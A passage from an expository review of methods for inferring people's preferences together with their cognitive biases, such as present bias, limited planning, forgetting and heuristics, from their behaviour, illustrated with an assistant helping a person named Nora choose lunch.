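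Recovering the biases themselves took about 12 minutes of driving per driver, in a simulator with traffic from real roads. The drivers were again simulated, and the method assumed that their rewards were known. In the grid world, the hardest bias to estimate was the bias against noticing parked cars. The penalty for hitting one is so large that even a driver with this bias usually notices them, so the bias rarely shows in the driving.

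### Planning

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When both are easy to find, they walk to the orange star. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer, they settle for the blue one. A model of noisily rational choice can't explain the switch, because it predicts choices from the true value of each route, which hasn't changed, and ignores how hard that value is to work out.

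In their own model, the person has a budget for each decision, such as the number of steps to search ahead. The person searches until the budget runs out and then acts on the best estimate so far. An observer doesn't see the budget, so the probability of an action is an average over possible budgets:

P(action) = Σ P(budget b) × P(action if the search stops at b).

This takes less computation than it might seem, because a search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way. If the search can give an answer whenever it stops, one long run also provides the answers for all the shorter ones.

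Jacob and colleagues tested this on five simulated maze-walkers with search depths from 1 to 20. The model predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a noisy-choice model, and inferred their search depths almost perfectly. The test was easy because the same model had generated the data.

The gains with real people were small. One dataset came from a game in which a speaker describes a colour so that a listener can pick it out from three. The budget here is the number of rounds the speaker spends reasoning about how the listener will interpret the description. With a separate budget for each level of player skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the noisy version. With a separate budget for each level of difficulty, it did worse than the noisy version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.6% to 43.8%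 for a competing model that varied how players explore rather than how long they search.

The inferred budgets were more informative than one would expect from these scores. They were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. An assistant could use such a budget to decide whether someone needs a hint, even if the budget barely helps predict their next move. But neither human test involved inferring what people value.

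*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from two datasets, one of 52 people crossing a simulated road and one of 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model adds up rewards explicitly for a limited number of steps, which can vary with the situation, and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. Steep discounting, by contrast, shrinks all later rewards, including those only a few steps away.

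The model predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions at the crossing and 72% of the drivers' actions on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that plans over the whole future. Using one fixed look-ahead gave 61% and 65%. Most of the gain for pedestrians therefore came from shortening the look-ahead, while most of the gain for drivers came from letting it vary. Simple imitation, which infers no reward, did best, at 69% and 79%.

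The new planning model improved the predictions but inferred much the same rewards as the standard method. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 on the crossing and 0.86 on the highway, nearly as high as the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Nobody knows whether either method's rewards correctly describe what people wanted.

It is also too early to treat the inferred look-ahead as a fact about a person. On the crossing, people whose look-ahead varied less tended to have higher anxiety scores, but the correlation was weak and no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues controlled for task performance. On the highway, the change in look-ahead near another car, which they linked to impulsivity, differed considerably between training runs.

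Choosing a model is hard partly because many everyday choices reveal nothing about how far ahead someone plans. If one of two streets to lunch is obviously shorter, someone who looks one corner ahead and someone who looks ten ahead will both take it. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, using simulated people in a planning task called Mouselab. Rewards are hidden in a branching tree, and the player pays a small cost for each one they reveal before choosing a path. The simulated players looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or five rewards they had revealed, giving six combinations.

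With a tree two levels deep, the observer identified the right combination one time in six, which is no better than guessing. Dubey and colleagues note that it identified the most limited players perfectly at this depth, but with such a low overall score it must have been giving the same answer for everybody. Accuracy rose to 65% with three levels, 80% with four and 88% with five. Deeper trees also need more clicks, and three levels often gave more information per click.

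An assistant may therefore learn less from a hundred easy lunch choices than from one awkward journey with several changes. To tell whether Nora is impatient or just doesn't look far ahead, it could show her the whole route with the later benefit marked. If she then chooses the better route, she probably hadn't looked that far ahead before.

### Memory

Zhu and colleagues give the most complete account of a memory limit, covering both the forgetting and an assistant that allows for it. All of it is simulated. In their T-shaped maze, the user must remember an object, such as a ball, and walk to the matching end. The user starts in the corridor, and the object is in a room at the bottom. The reward for reaching the correct end falls from nearly 1 towards 0.1 as time passes, and the wrong end gives no reward.

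Forgetting has one parameter, θ, the probability that each stored sighting of the object turns into a blank at each step. With θ = 0.4, a sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If the user looks three times, and those sightings go through three, two and one steps of forgetting, at least one survives with probability of about 80%, so a forgetful user has good reason to keep looking at the object.

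Forgetting also makes beliefs harder to update. A perfect reasoner can update yesterday's belief with today's observation and then discard the observation. Because this user may have forgotten an old sighting since yesterday, they have to work out the belief again from the observations they still remember. Once they have forgotten every sighting of the ball, their belief returns to even odds between the two ends.

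Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of eleven values of θ, so each user had adapted to their own memory. With θ = 0, the user took one step down, saw the object and went straight to the correct end. With θ = 0.4, the user looked at the object extra times. With θ = 0.7, the user sometimes set off, forgot, and went back to check. With θ = 1, the user skipped the room and guessed, since looking would have wasted time. Adding noise to a perfect policy wouldn't produce this pattern, because more noise means more wandering, and the user with the worst memory took one of the most direct routes.

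The assistant sees the user's actions and surroundings but not θ or what the user remembers. To estimate both, Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. It keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each of them, a set of guesses about what the memory contains. After each action, the program:

1. runs one round of forgetting on every guessed memory, using its own θ;
2. works out what a user with that memory would believe;
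3. works out how probable the observed action is for a user with that belief;
4. gives more weight to the guesses that made the action more probable.

Suppose the user turns back towards the room. If θ is 0.1, most guessed memories still contain the ball, and the probability of turning back might be 5%. If θ is 0.7, most no longer contain it, and the probability might be 60%. Seeing that one turn would then multiply the odds of 0.7 against 0.1 by twelve. The number of possible memories grows too quickly with time for exact calculation, but the computation the filter needs at each step grows only in proportion to the length of the record.

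After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.009. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter was slow to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with those memory values often behave alike. Inference was slower and less accurate at the highest setting of the choice-sharpness parameter, but the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether a high setting means more noise or less.

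The filter was given the maze, the reward, the form of forgetting and the user's policy for each θ. The result shows that a filter can infer how forgetful a person is from their actions when the rest of the model is right, but not that it can infer goals and forgetfulness together.

The assistance test also depends on assumptions about how people take advice. The simulated user always believes a reminder, which restores the lost sighting, but follows a direct instruction only when very unsure what to do. The assistant learned both which kind of help suited the user's memory and when to give it. It gave reminders late in the trip, just before the turn, and gave a user with no memory one instruction, at the last step. The main results show which help the assistant chose and when, but do not compare the users' scores with what a fixed reminder would have achieved.

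Real memory is more complicated, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and even simple models of it differ. In their model, people forget as time passes. In the model that Dubey and colleagues use, the person keeps only the most recent few items, so new information pushes out the old. The first model predicts that Nora would forget the café's street after a long quiet walk, and the second predicts that she would forget it after reading five messages. To find out which model is more accurate, the assistant would have to vary the delay and the number of interruptions separately. If interruptions cause the forgetting, an early reminder could make things worse by pushing out something else.

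### Reaction time

The models so far leave out reaction time, so an assistant that relies on them may treat whatever Nora does just after a message as her response to it. If she takes another step towards the doughnut shop 50 milliseconds after her phone buzzes, she hasn't had time to reject the advice. *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Crowley, Coutaz and colleagues, 2022) puts human reflexes at 80 to 300 milliseconds, and a response that involves reading and choosing takes longer.

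Reaction delays are skewed because people sometimes respond much more slowly than usual but rarely much faster. A common model, the ex-Gaussian distribution, treats each delay as the sum of a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ and an independent exponential variable with mean τ. The average delay is μ + τ and the variance is σ² + τ². Roughly, μ and σ describe the bulk of the responses, and τ describes the long tail of slow ones.

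Suppose μ is 400 milliseconds, σ is 50 and τ is 150. The average delay is 550 milliseconds, and about 1.9% of responses take longer than a second. Under a normal distribution with the same average and spread, only 0.2% would. Suppose Nora is then distracted and her average rises to 700 milliseconds. If all her responses have slowed equally, so that μ is 550, about 5% take longer than a second. If τ has doubled instead, about 14% do. An assistant that used only her average delay couldn't distinguish these cases, and might allow far too little time.

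Reaction time grows by a roughly constant amount each time the number of options doubles (Hick's law). People also react more slowly when they are tired, when a signal is faint or unexpected, or when it arrives while they are still dealing with an earlier one. Lapses of attention mostly stretch the slow tail of the distribution. The parameters μ and τ describe only the shape of the curve, and different mental processes can produce the same shape, so μ is not necessarily the time for seeing and moving, nor τ the time for thinking.

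To fit the curve, the assistant needs many timed responses from the same person in similar conditions. It should not discard the slow ones as outliers, because they contain most of the information about τ. If it stops waiting after two seconds, it should record "longer than two seconds" rather than nothing. Phone messages need another stage in the model, because most of the delay may be the hour before Nora looks at her phone, which has little to do with how fast she reacts after seeing the message. Response times can also be evidence of how strongly someone prefers an option, if the assistant first accounts for these other causes of delay.

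### Simple rules instead of limited optimisation

In all the above models of attention, planning and memory, people do the best they can within some limit, apart from a little noise. A rival school, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, holds that people mostly use simple rules that suit their surroundings. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, defend this view and share Simon's objection to treating bounded rationality as a kind of utility maximisation. They argue that maximisation needs a known set of possible situations and outcomes. When the person doesn't know what could happen, the best choice is ill-defined, so a limited optimiser has nothing to approximate.

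In tallying, a person counts the points in favour of each option and ignores how important they are. In lexicographic search, they compare options on the most important feature and look at the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can lead directly to a decision.

The two views often predict the same choice, but lexicographic rules are a clear case where they differ. Suppose Nora goes to the nearer café if it is more than three minutes nearer, and otherwise to the cheaper one. Café A is three minutes away and costs $12, B is five minutes away and costs $10, and C is seven minutes away and costs $8. She picks B over A and C over B, since each pair is only two minutes apart, but she picks A over C, which is four minutes further. Under noisily rational choice, no assignment of values to the three cafés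 produces this cycle, and adding a fixed default doesn't help. Nora would also choose A over C even if C were free, whereas an assistant that fitted a smooth trade-off between price and distance would predict that a large enough discount would change her choice.

The views also disagree about whether extra information helps. A person who optimises while accounting for the effort of getting information should do no worse on average when that effort disappears. Heuristics researchers expect that ignoring information can sometimes make people more accurate, which they call the "less is more" effect. Someone who judges cafés from a handful of visits can easily mistake chance for a pattern if she weighs ten features, and a rule that uses only one or two makes this less likely. If this is right, an assistant that adds facts to a decision may make it worse even when Nora has plenty of time to read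 them.

Defenders of optimisation can reply that adopting a good rule is a sensible use of limited resources, and some have recast heuristics as an extreme case of Bayesian inference. Fu and Sridharan object that this work covers only basic rules in simple problems, where the modeller already knows the possible states and outcomes. Their own experiments test whether simple rules help a simulated robot work out which object a user means, so they don't show whether people use such rules.

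Kim and colleagues' driving data offer a small test with real people. They included a rule based only on the time until a collision. On the highway, it predicted 79% of drivers' actions, more than their reward-learning model and the same share as imitation. The tie may mean only that both mostly predicted the most common action. On the pedestrian crossing, the same kind of rule predicted only 49% of actions, and its rate of successful crossings was far from people's. A rule that suits one environment can fail in another, as the heuristics school would expect. An assistant that adopts this view therefore has to learn which rule a person uses and where, since a rule that predicts Nora's lunch choices may not predict her pension choices.

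## Inferring preferences and biases together from behaviour

An assistant that has watched Nora choose lunch for a week doesn't know how much she likes the café or how steeply she discounts the future, and it needs to know one to work out the other. If she likes the café far more than doughnuts, only steep discounting can explain why she keeps ending up in the doughnut shop. If she discounts gently, she can't like the café much more than doughnuts. Researchers had already inferred the preferences of people with false beliefs, and Evans and Goodman had published work on the preferences of bounded agents in 2015. In 2016, Evans and colleagues inferred a person's preferences, beliefs and biases jointly from the same actions. Several later methods replace one part of this method.

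### A choice rule with a delay

In their model, a person plans by imagining each action, where it would lead, and what she would do once there. Every imagined moment has a delay, d, which is the number of steps between it and the present. The value of taking action a in state s at delay d is

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, d + 1, a′).

Here U(s, a) is the reward she gets from the action itself, and dividing by 1 + kd discounts it hyperbolically. The average is over the states s′ she might reach next and the actions a′ she expects to take there. She then chooses by the noisily rational rule, with probability proportional to exp(α × EU(s, d, a)). The two rules depend on each other, because the value of turning left depends on what she would do at the next corner, which depends on the values there, and so on until she reaches a restaurant.

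When the agent actually acts, d is 0. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use to predict a′, which is a single function argument in the program. The naive agent applies the choice rule at delay d + 1, as if her later self would still measure delays from today. The sophisticated agent applies it at delay 0, which is the delay her later self will use when she chooses.

Discounting shrinks the differences between distant options while α stays the same, so a naive agent expects her future choices to be closer to random than they will be. This side effect is probably harmless on a small map, but it makes her wrong about the noise in her future choices as well as her future impatience.

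### The prior and the search

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five things: her utilities, her beliefs, her k, her α, and her type, which is non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. Her beliefs are probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open, and she updates them by Bayes' rule when she sees the shop's door. Before it is given any of her actions, the program treats the five as independent and every value within a fixed range as equally likely.

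The program then calculates the probability that a given person would take a given walk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Combining this with the prior gives the posterior probability of each possible person. To do this by enumeration, the program replaces each continuous quantity with a short list of values and tries every combination. With ten values for each of three restaurants, five for k, six for α, six for one belief, and three types, it would have to work out how each of 540,000 possible people plans. Dynamic programming, which stores the answer to each subproblem for reuse, keeps this manageable on a small map, but each additional quantity with ten values multiplies the work by ten.

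Enumeration also keeps every combination of preferences and biases that fits the behaviour, whereas a search for the single best one would discard the rest. This matters because several quite different combinations can usually explain the same short walk.

### The restaurant grid

The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. On one walk, the person sets off along the shortest route to the café, comes close to the farther doughnut branch, and goes in. On another, she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids this branch.

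An example with made-up distances shows what can be inferred from the walks. The nearer doughnut branch is 9 steps from the start, in another direction. The short route to the café takes 12 steps and, after 9 of them, reaches a corner 1 step from the farther branch. The long route takes 14 steps. In this example, k is 1, the café is worth r times as much as a doughnut, and noise and the effort of walking are ignored.

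At the start, a doughnut from the nearer branch is worth 1/10 and the café r/13. A naive person sets off for the café only if r is above 1.3. At the corner, the doughnut is worth 1/2 and the café r/4, so she gives in only if r is below 2. Someone who walks past the turning for the nearer branch and then gives in at the farther one must therefore value the café at between 1.3 and 2 times a doughnut.

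If a sophisticated person takes the long route, we can similarly infer that r is between 1.5 and 2. With r at 1.6, for example, she can see from the start that she would give in at the corner, where the doughnut is worth 1/2 and the café 0.4. She compares the café by the long route, worth 1.6/15, with the nearer doughnut branch, worth 1/10, and takes the long route. This is the better option only if r is above 1.5, and if r were above 2 she would trust herself on the short route.

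The assistant doesn't know k either. For the naive walk, r has to lie between (1 + 12k)/(1 + 9k) and (1 + 3k)/(1 + k). That range is 1.16 to 1.18 at k = 0.1, and 1.33 to 2.82 at k = 10. If k is 1/15 or less, no value of r produces the walk. A single lunch is therefore evidence against a small k, because few values of r would produce the walk with a small k. It also limits how much she can prefer the café.

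Evans and colleagues' program reached a similar conclusion on their own map. From the naive walk, it inferred either that the person's choices were very noisy, or that she was naive and valued the café more than the doughnut, but not too much more. Each restaurant on the map gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is most tempting just before the person eats it.

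If the person may also be misinformed, her behaviour has more possible explanations. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and she takes the long route, which passes it. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and found the door locked. The posterior links her preferences to her beliefs. The walk is evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is uninformative about noodles if she knew the shop was closed.

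Evans and colleagues also gave the program records of three lunches on slightly different maps. The person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. Counting her choices would suggest that she prefers doughnuts. A version of the model without time inconsistency gave the same result and had to treat the detour as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, which rose when they lowered the prior probability of high noise.

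### What human judges made of the walks

The walkers were invented, so there were no true preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to explain the same walks, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area, and they saw two earlier lunches that suggested the walker liked the café. They then rated four explanations for one of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. Other explanations, such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk, scored lower.

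The second experiment gave no such background, and participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the detour. Most of these matched something in the model. For each walk, the same three kinds of explanation were likeliest for participants and for the model, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and plain preferences, such as liking one doughnut branch better than the other. With the made-up distances, temptation explains the walk only within a narrow range of utilities, whereas someone who thinks the nearer branch is shut will walk past it over a much wider range. This may be why the model ranked temptation lower.

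In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but that figure is a single program's confidence, while the 54% is a share of people, each of whom may have been sure or unsure. The result is also weak, because an even split falls within the paper's 95% margin of 7 points, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a wider margin of about 14. The experiment does show that many people don't assume that whatever someone chooses most often is what they like best.

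All three experiments test whether the program draws the same inferences as human onlookers. Onlookers can all make the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Two selves instead of a discount curve

Hyperbolic discounting is one explanation of why a person chooses the doughnut when it is near. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Alexander Peysakhovich uses another, in which an impulsive self and a planning self have different reward functions. The impulsive self values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. The planning self, which is dieting, values them at −1 and 1. The planning self makes the choice, but self-control carries a penalty of ψ times the value the impulsive self gives up. The doughnut is therefore worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ,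 so the person drinks the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

The impulsive self also discounts more steeply. Suppose a one-day wait multiplies its rewards by 0.6 and the planning self's by 0.99. If the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the penalty for resisting the doughnut is only 0.6ψ, so they choose the smoothie as long as ψ is at most 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore eats a doughnut today but orders the smoothie for tomorrow, even though each self discounts exponentially.

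Peysakhovich simulated a person of this kind on a grid with one doughnut and one smoothie. From far away, the person walked to the smoothie by a path that avoided the doughnut. From close by, the person ate the doughnut. Even with 50 walks from every starting square and the true discount rates, ordinary IRL inferred that the person liked doughnuts. It fits a single reward function, which can explain why someone standing next to a doughnut eats it only if the doughnut has a positive value. An assistant using this result would offer the person a doughnut rather than nothing, which makes them worse off by the planning self's standard.

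An IRL program that assumed the right two-self model correctly inferred that only the impulsive self liked doughnuts. The two versions of the model differ in whether the impulsive self anticipates that the planning self will overrule it later. The program still ranked the foods correctly when it assumed this anticipation and the person lacked it, but it failed just as ordinary IRL had when it wrongly assumed the person lacked it.

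The method can distinguish the two selves only because their discount rates differ. In the version with anticipation, the person acts to maximise the planning self's total plus ψ times the impulsive self's total. If both selves discounted at the same rate, the person would behave exactly like someone with a single self whose reward function was the weighted sum of theirs. The evidence for a second self therefore comes only from how choices change with distance, so a record of Nora only at the doughnut counter would provide none.

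The model is also attractive because it specifies which self's reward counts as the person's own, but it does so only by assumption. It is also hard to fit. Peysakhovich found that methods that improve a guess step by step got stuck on very poor answers, and had to use a slower search over many guesses at once. All the data were simulated.

### Learning the bias from data

Evans and Peysakhovich both specified the bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn it instead in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They modelled the person's planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, the program adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. It can then freeze the network and infer the rewards on a new map by adjusting them until the policies match again.

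No amount of data can determine both the planner and the rewards without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two methods, each with a different assumption. The first assumed that the person's rewards were known on some maps. It learned the planner from 7,000 of these maps, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. The second assumed that the person was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both methods also assumed that the person plans the same way on every map.

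The test used twelve simulated people on 14-by-14 grids. Six were an optimal planner, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who misjudged how reliably their moves would work. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

Shah and colleagues used the same kind of network throughout. They got an average of 67% by assuming that everyone was optimal and 80% by assuming that everyone was noisily rational. Learning the planner from known rewards gave 89.5%. The method that started from near-optimality gave 85 to 86%, but it scored close to zero without that starting point.

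Learning the bias helped, but the network's approximate planning limited its score. For the noise-free naive discounter, learning the bias raised the score from 86% to 91%, but an exact planner that ignored the bias scored 96%. The exact planner did well partly because the test was easy. A biased walker who eventually reaches the best square has shown where it is, and the score requires little else. Nora would be a harder case because she often doesn't reach the café.

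Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning lost far more than learning the bias gained, but their results for noisy people look different. For the noisy naive discounter, the exact planner scored 48% and the learned one 98.5%, and over all twelve people the averages were 72% and 89.5%. However, the exact planner scored only 9% with a person who was noisy but otherwise unbiased, so it was probably a poor match for noise of any kind. An exact planner with a suitable noise level might have done much better, but the comparison doesn't include one. The safest conclusion is that a learned planner is only sometimes worth the data it needs, and people are unlikely to provide 7,000 complete policies with their true rewards.

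### When a bias helps

Another surprising result from Shah and colleagues is that the method that learned from known rewards did better with the noisy version of the person than with the noise-free version in five cases out of six. Chan and colleagues, whose simulations showed how badly a wrong model can do, have an explanation. Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour if the assistant models the irrationality correctly.

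Noise is the simplest case. Someone who always picks the better option will eat at the café every day, whether it is worth 1 more than a doughnut or 3 more. A noisily rational person with α = 1 picks the café 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% if it is 3, so a few weeks of lunches would distinguish the two values. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, noisy choices identify the reward completely while rational choices give no information about it. Inferring the reward this way requires knowing α, since a difference of 1 with α = 3 also produces 95%.

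Systematic biases can help in the same way. On the restaurant grid, a person who doesn't discount would walk to the café and eat there if she preferred it even slightly, so the assistant would learn only that r is above 1. If k is 1, the naive person's lapse shows that r is between 1.3 and 2. The lapse is more informative because it depends on how much she likes each option, while correct behaviour often depends only on which one she prefers.

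To test how general this is, Chan and colleagues changed the equation for optimal planning one part at a time. They simulated people who were noisy, optimistic, short-sighted, averse to losses or biased in other ways, and tested them on 20 small random problems, each with 64 candidate reward functions. With 30 observed steps, every kind of bias except the one based on loss aversion had some strength at which the assistant inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person, and optimism helped most. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

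A repeat of the test used a simulated driver merging into traffic, whose preferences had four possible settings. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, every setting led to much the same manoeuvre, and the assistant typically gave the true setting a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. The probability was 44% when the driver planned 5 steps ahead and 50% with 3 steps. The short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, which made their preference obvious.

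Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. An assistant that watches everyday life can learn from people's lapses. If it discarded Nora's doughnut lunches as unrepresentative, it would lose some of the best evidence about how strongly she prefers the café. But these results assume that the assistant has the right model of the bias, or something close to it. In the simulations, an assistant that confused two kinds of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed that errors were random.

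### Larger datasets and real people

The largest application of IRL to real people does not model biases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function captures how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Using it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The method assumes that travellers choose rationally, apart from noise. This may be good enough for recommending routes, but the method would record a habitual detour as a preference for the detour.

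Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust's survey covers their ways of avoiding the computation that enumeration requires. The basic method solves the whole planning problem again for every candidate reward function. Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided this by estimating from the data how often people take each action in each situation, and using these frequencies to forecast what a person will do later. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the program then has to solve only a few sets of linear equations, once, at the start.

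The shortcut assumes that people correctly predict their own behaviour. A sophisticated discounter does, but a naive one doesn't, so the observed frequencies would not match what she expects to do. An assistant for someone like Nora would need a modified version that represents her behaviour and her expectations separately.

Several projects avoid joint inference by studying situations in which the goal is obvious. Anderson and colleagues (2025), cited by Rawat and Rust, studied professional tennis players. Because a server wants to win the game, the researchers could take the reward as known and infer what each player believed about the chances of winning after different serves. Banerjee and colleagues also took the reward as known and left inferring rewards and attention biases together to future work.

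Schultheis and colleagues did the same for discounting, using the times at which a simulated person switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally valuable at the moment of switching, so the program searches for the discount function that makes their values equal at all the observed switches. For example, if someone who discounts hyperbolically is choosing between $100 and $110 a day later, and changes her mind x days before the first payment, she must have k = 1/(10 − x). A switch nine days ahead gives k = 1, and a switch five days ahead gives k = 0.2. In both of their simulated problems, the difference between the actions' values at the switches was smallest close to the true parameters, even after they added random errors to the switching times.

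*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the recent method most similar to that of Evans and colleagues, but applies it to language models' choices in a repeated game rather than to people's. Its choice rule includes a discount factor, a tendency to repeat earlier choices, occasional lapses, and a mixture of planning to the end of the game and planning one step ahead. A player who contributes little may care little about others, plan badly, or discount later benefits, and the method estimates how much each explains the player's choices. Researchers could fit the same rule to people, but people's lapses may not resemble a language model's.

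People's behaviour also changes as they learn what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for learning about people's suboptimality, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume that the person's policy stays fixed. If Nora is still finding out whether she likes the café, she may set off for it and turn back for reasons unrelated to temptation. A program that assumes her preferences are settled could mistake this for weakness of will.

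Kim and colleagues' experiments on road crossing and overtaking come closest to joint inference with real people. They estimated rewards and planning depth together but did not model time inconsistency. For present bias, the evidence that joint inference recovers what people want still comes from simulated people and from people's judgements about invented characters.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on whether the goal is ever obvious, how much is known about the bias, and how many decisions the assistant can observe.

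1. Look for situations in which the goal is clear, such as catching a train, and estimate the bias there with the reward held fixed. For discounting, the most useful records are the times at which the person changes course. Since easy situations reveal little, as Dubey and colleagues found for planning depth, a few well-chosen ones may be worth more than months of routine.
2. If the likely bias is known but the data amount to a few days of behaviour, use Evans and colleagues' method with a short list of types. Replace the uniform prior on discounting with one based on experiments, and include false beliefs among the explanations. Expect a range of preferences rather than a single answer.
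3. If several biases are plausible, fit each of them and compare the preferences they imply. If these agree on what would help, the assistant can act without knowing which bias is right. If they disagree, it should look for a situation in which the biases predict different actions, or ask. Time spent getting the type of bias right is worth more than time spent refining its strength.
4. Use a two-self model only with records of the same temptation from near and far. Without this variation, the program can't separate the impulsive self's rewards from the planning self's.
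5. Consider learning the planner from data only with thousands of demonstrations, many of them with known rewards. This means pooling people, and the pooled planner will be wrong for anyone whose biases are unusual.
6. With millions of records and no reason to suspect a systematic bias, ordinary IRL is the practical choice, because it is the only one of these methods that has worked at that scale.
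7. If there is good reason to suspect a bias and none of the models fits, don't fall back on noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues found that this can be worse than learning nothing, so the assistant should keep its prior and ask Nora what she wants, preferably before lunch.

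## When behaviour does not settle what the person wants

The methods described so far choose between explanations of Nora's behaviour by how well they fit what she did. Sometimes two explanations fit equally well, however long the assistant watches, and call for different help. This can happen because the assistant doesn't know how she plans. Even when it knows exactly how she plans, several reward functions can produce the same behaviour, which is called partial identifiability. Misspecification is a separate problem, in which the assistant infers her preferences using a human model that doesn't match her.

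### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an assistant that already knows a person's whole policy, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, the function that turns rewards into behaviour. Their argument that it can't do so goes as follows:

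1. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into Nora's policy. For example, a planner could ignore the rewards and always return what Nora does. Her behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
2. The assistant can't limit the damage by being cautious. Call the shortfall from the best possible result its regret. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any assistant could have.
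3. The usual cure for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. The complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so no pair that fits Nora can be much simpler than her policy.
4. Three useless pairs are almost that simple, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever Nora does and 0 for anything else. The last reverses the signs, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and whatever Nora does gets −1.
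5. The sensible pair, in which Nora likes the café and has trouble with doughnuts, is more complex, because it has to specify how biased she is in every situation.
6. A preference for simplicity would therefore select a useless pair.

Reversing the signs also works on the sensible pair, which describes Nora as fairly good at getting what she wants. The reversed pair describes her as equally good at getting what she hates. Both pairs predict the same behaviour and are almost equally complex, but an assistant that served the reversed reward function would do the worst thing it could.

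Step 5 is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann point to biases such as anchoring, where irrelevant numbers like the last digits of a social security number change what people will pay. A sensible account of anchoring has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and between people, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple formula.

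These points show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than Nora's policy, which is complex too. The shortest program for her policy may work by calculating what someone with her goals and limits would do. In that case, the sensible pair is about as simple as any, and the useless pairs are slightly more complex. A similar argument would seem to rule out finding the laws of physics, since a "law" that lists every event fits the evidence perfectly.

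A defender can answer that the sensible pair has to both produce the behaviour and classify some of it as mistakes, and nobody knows a short program that extracts the mistakes from the behaviour. The choice between accounts also matters more here than in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But two accounts of Nora's preferences can predict the same lunches and still require an assistant to help her in opposite ways.

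The reversed pair remains a problem even if step 5 is false, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the two minus signs took ten bits, the reversed pair would be about a thousand times less likely than the original. How many bits they take depends on the programming language, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

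People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A modest one, that people are better at getting what they want than at avoiding it, rules out the reversed pair. Shah and colleagues needed a similar assumption for their learned planners, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward plans the same way in every task as someone who perfectly minimises its negative.

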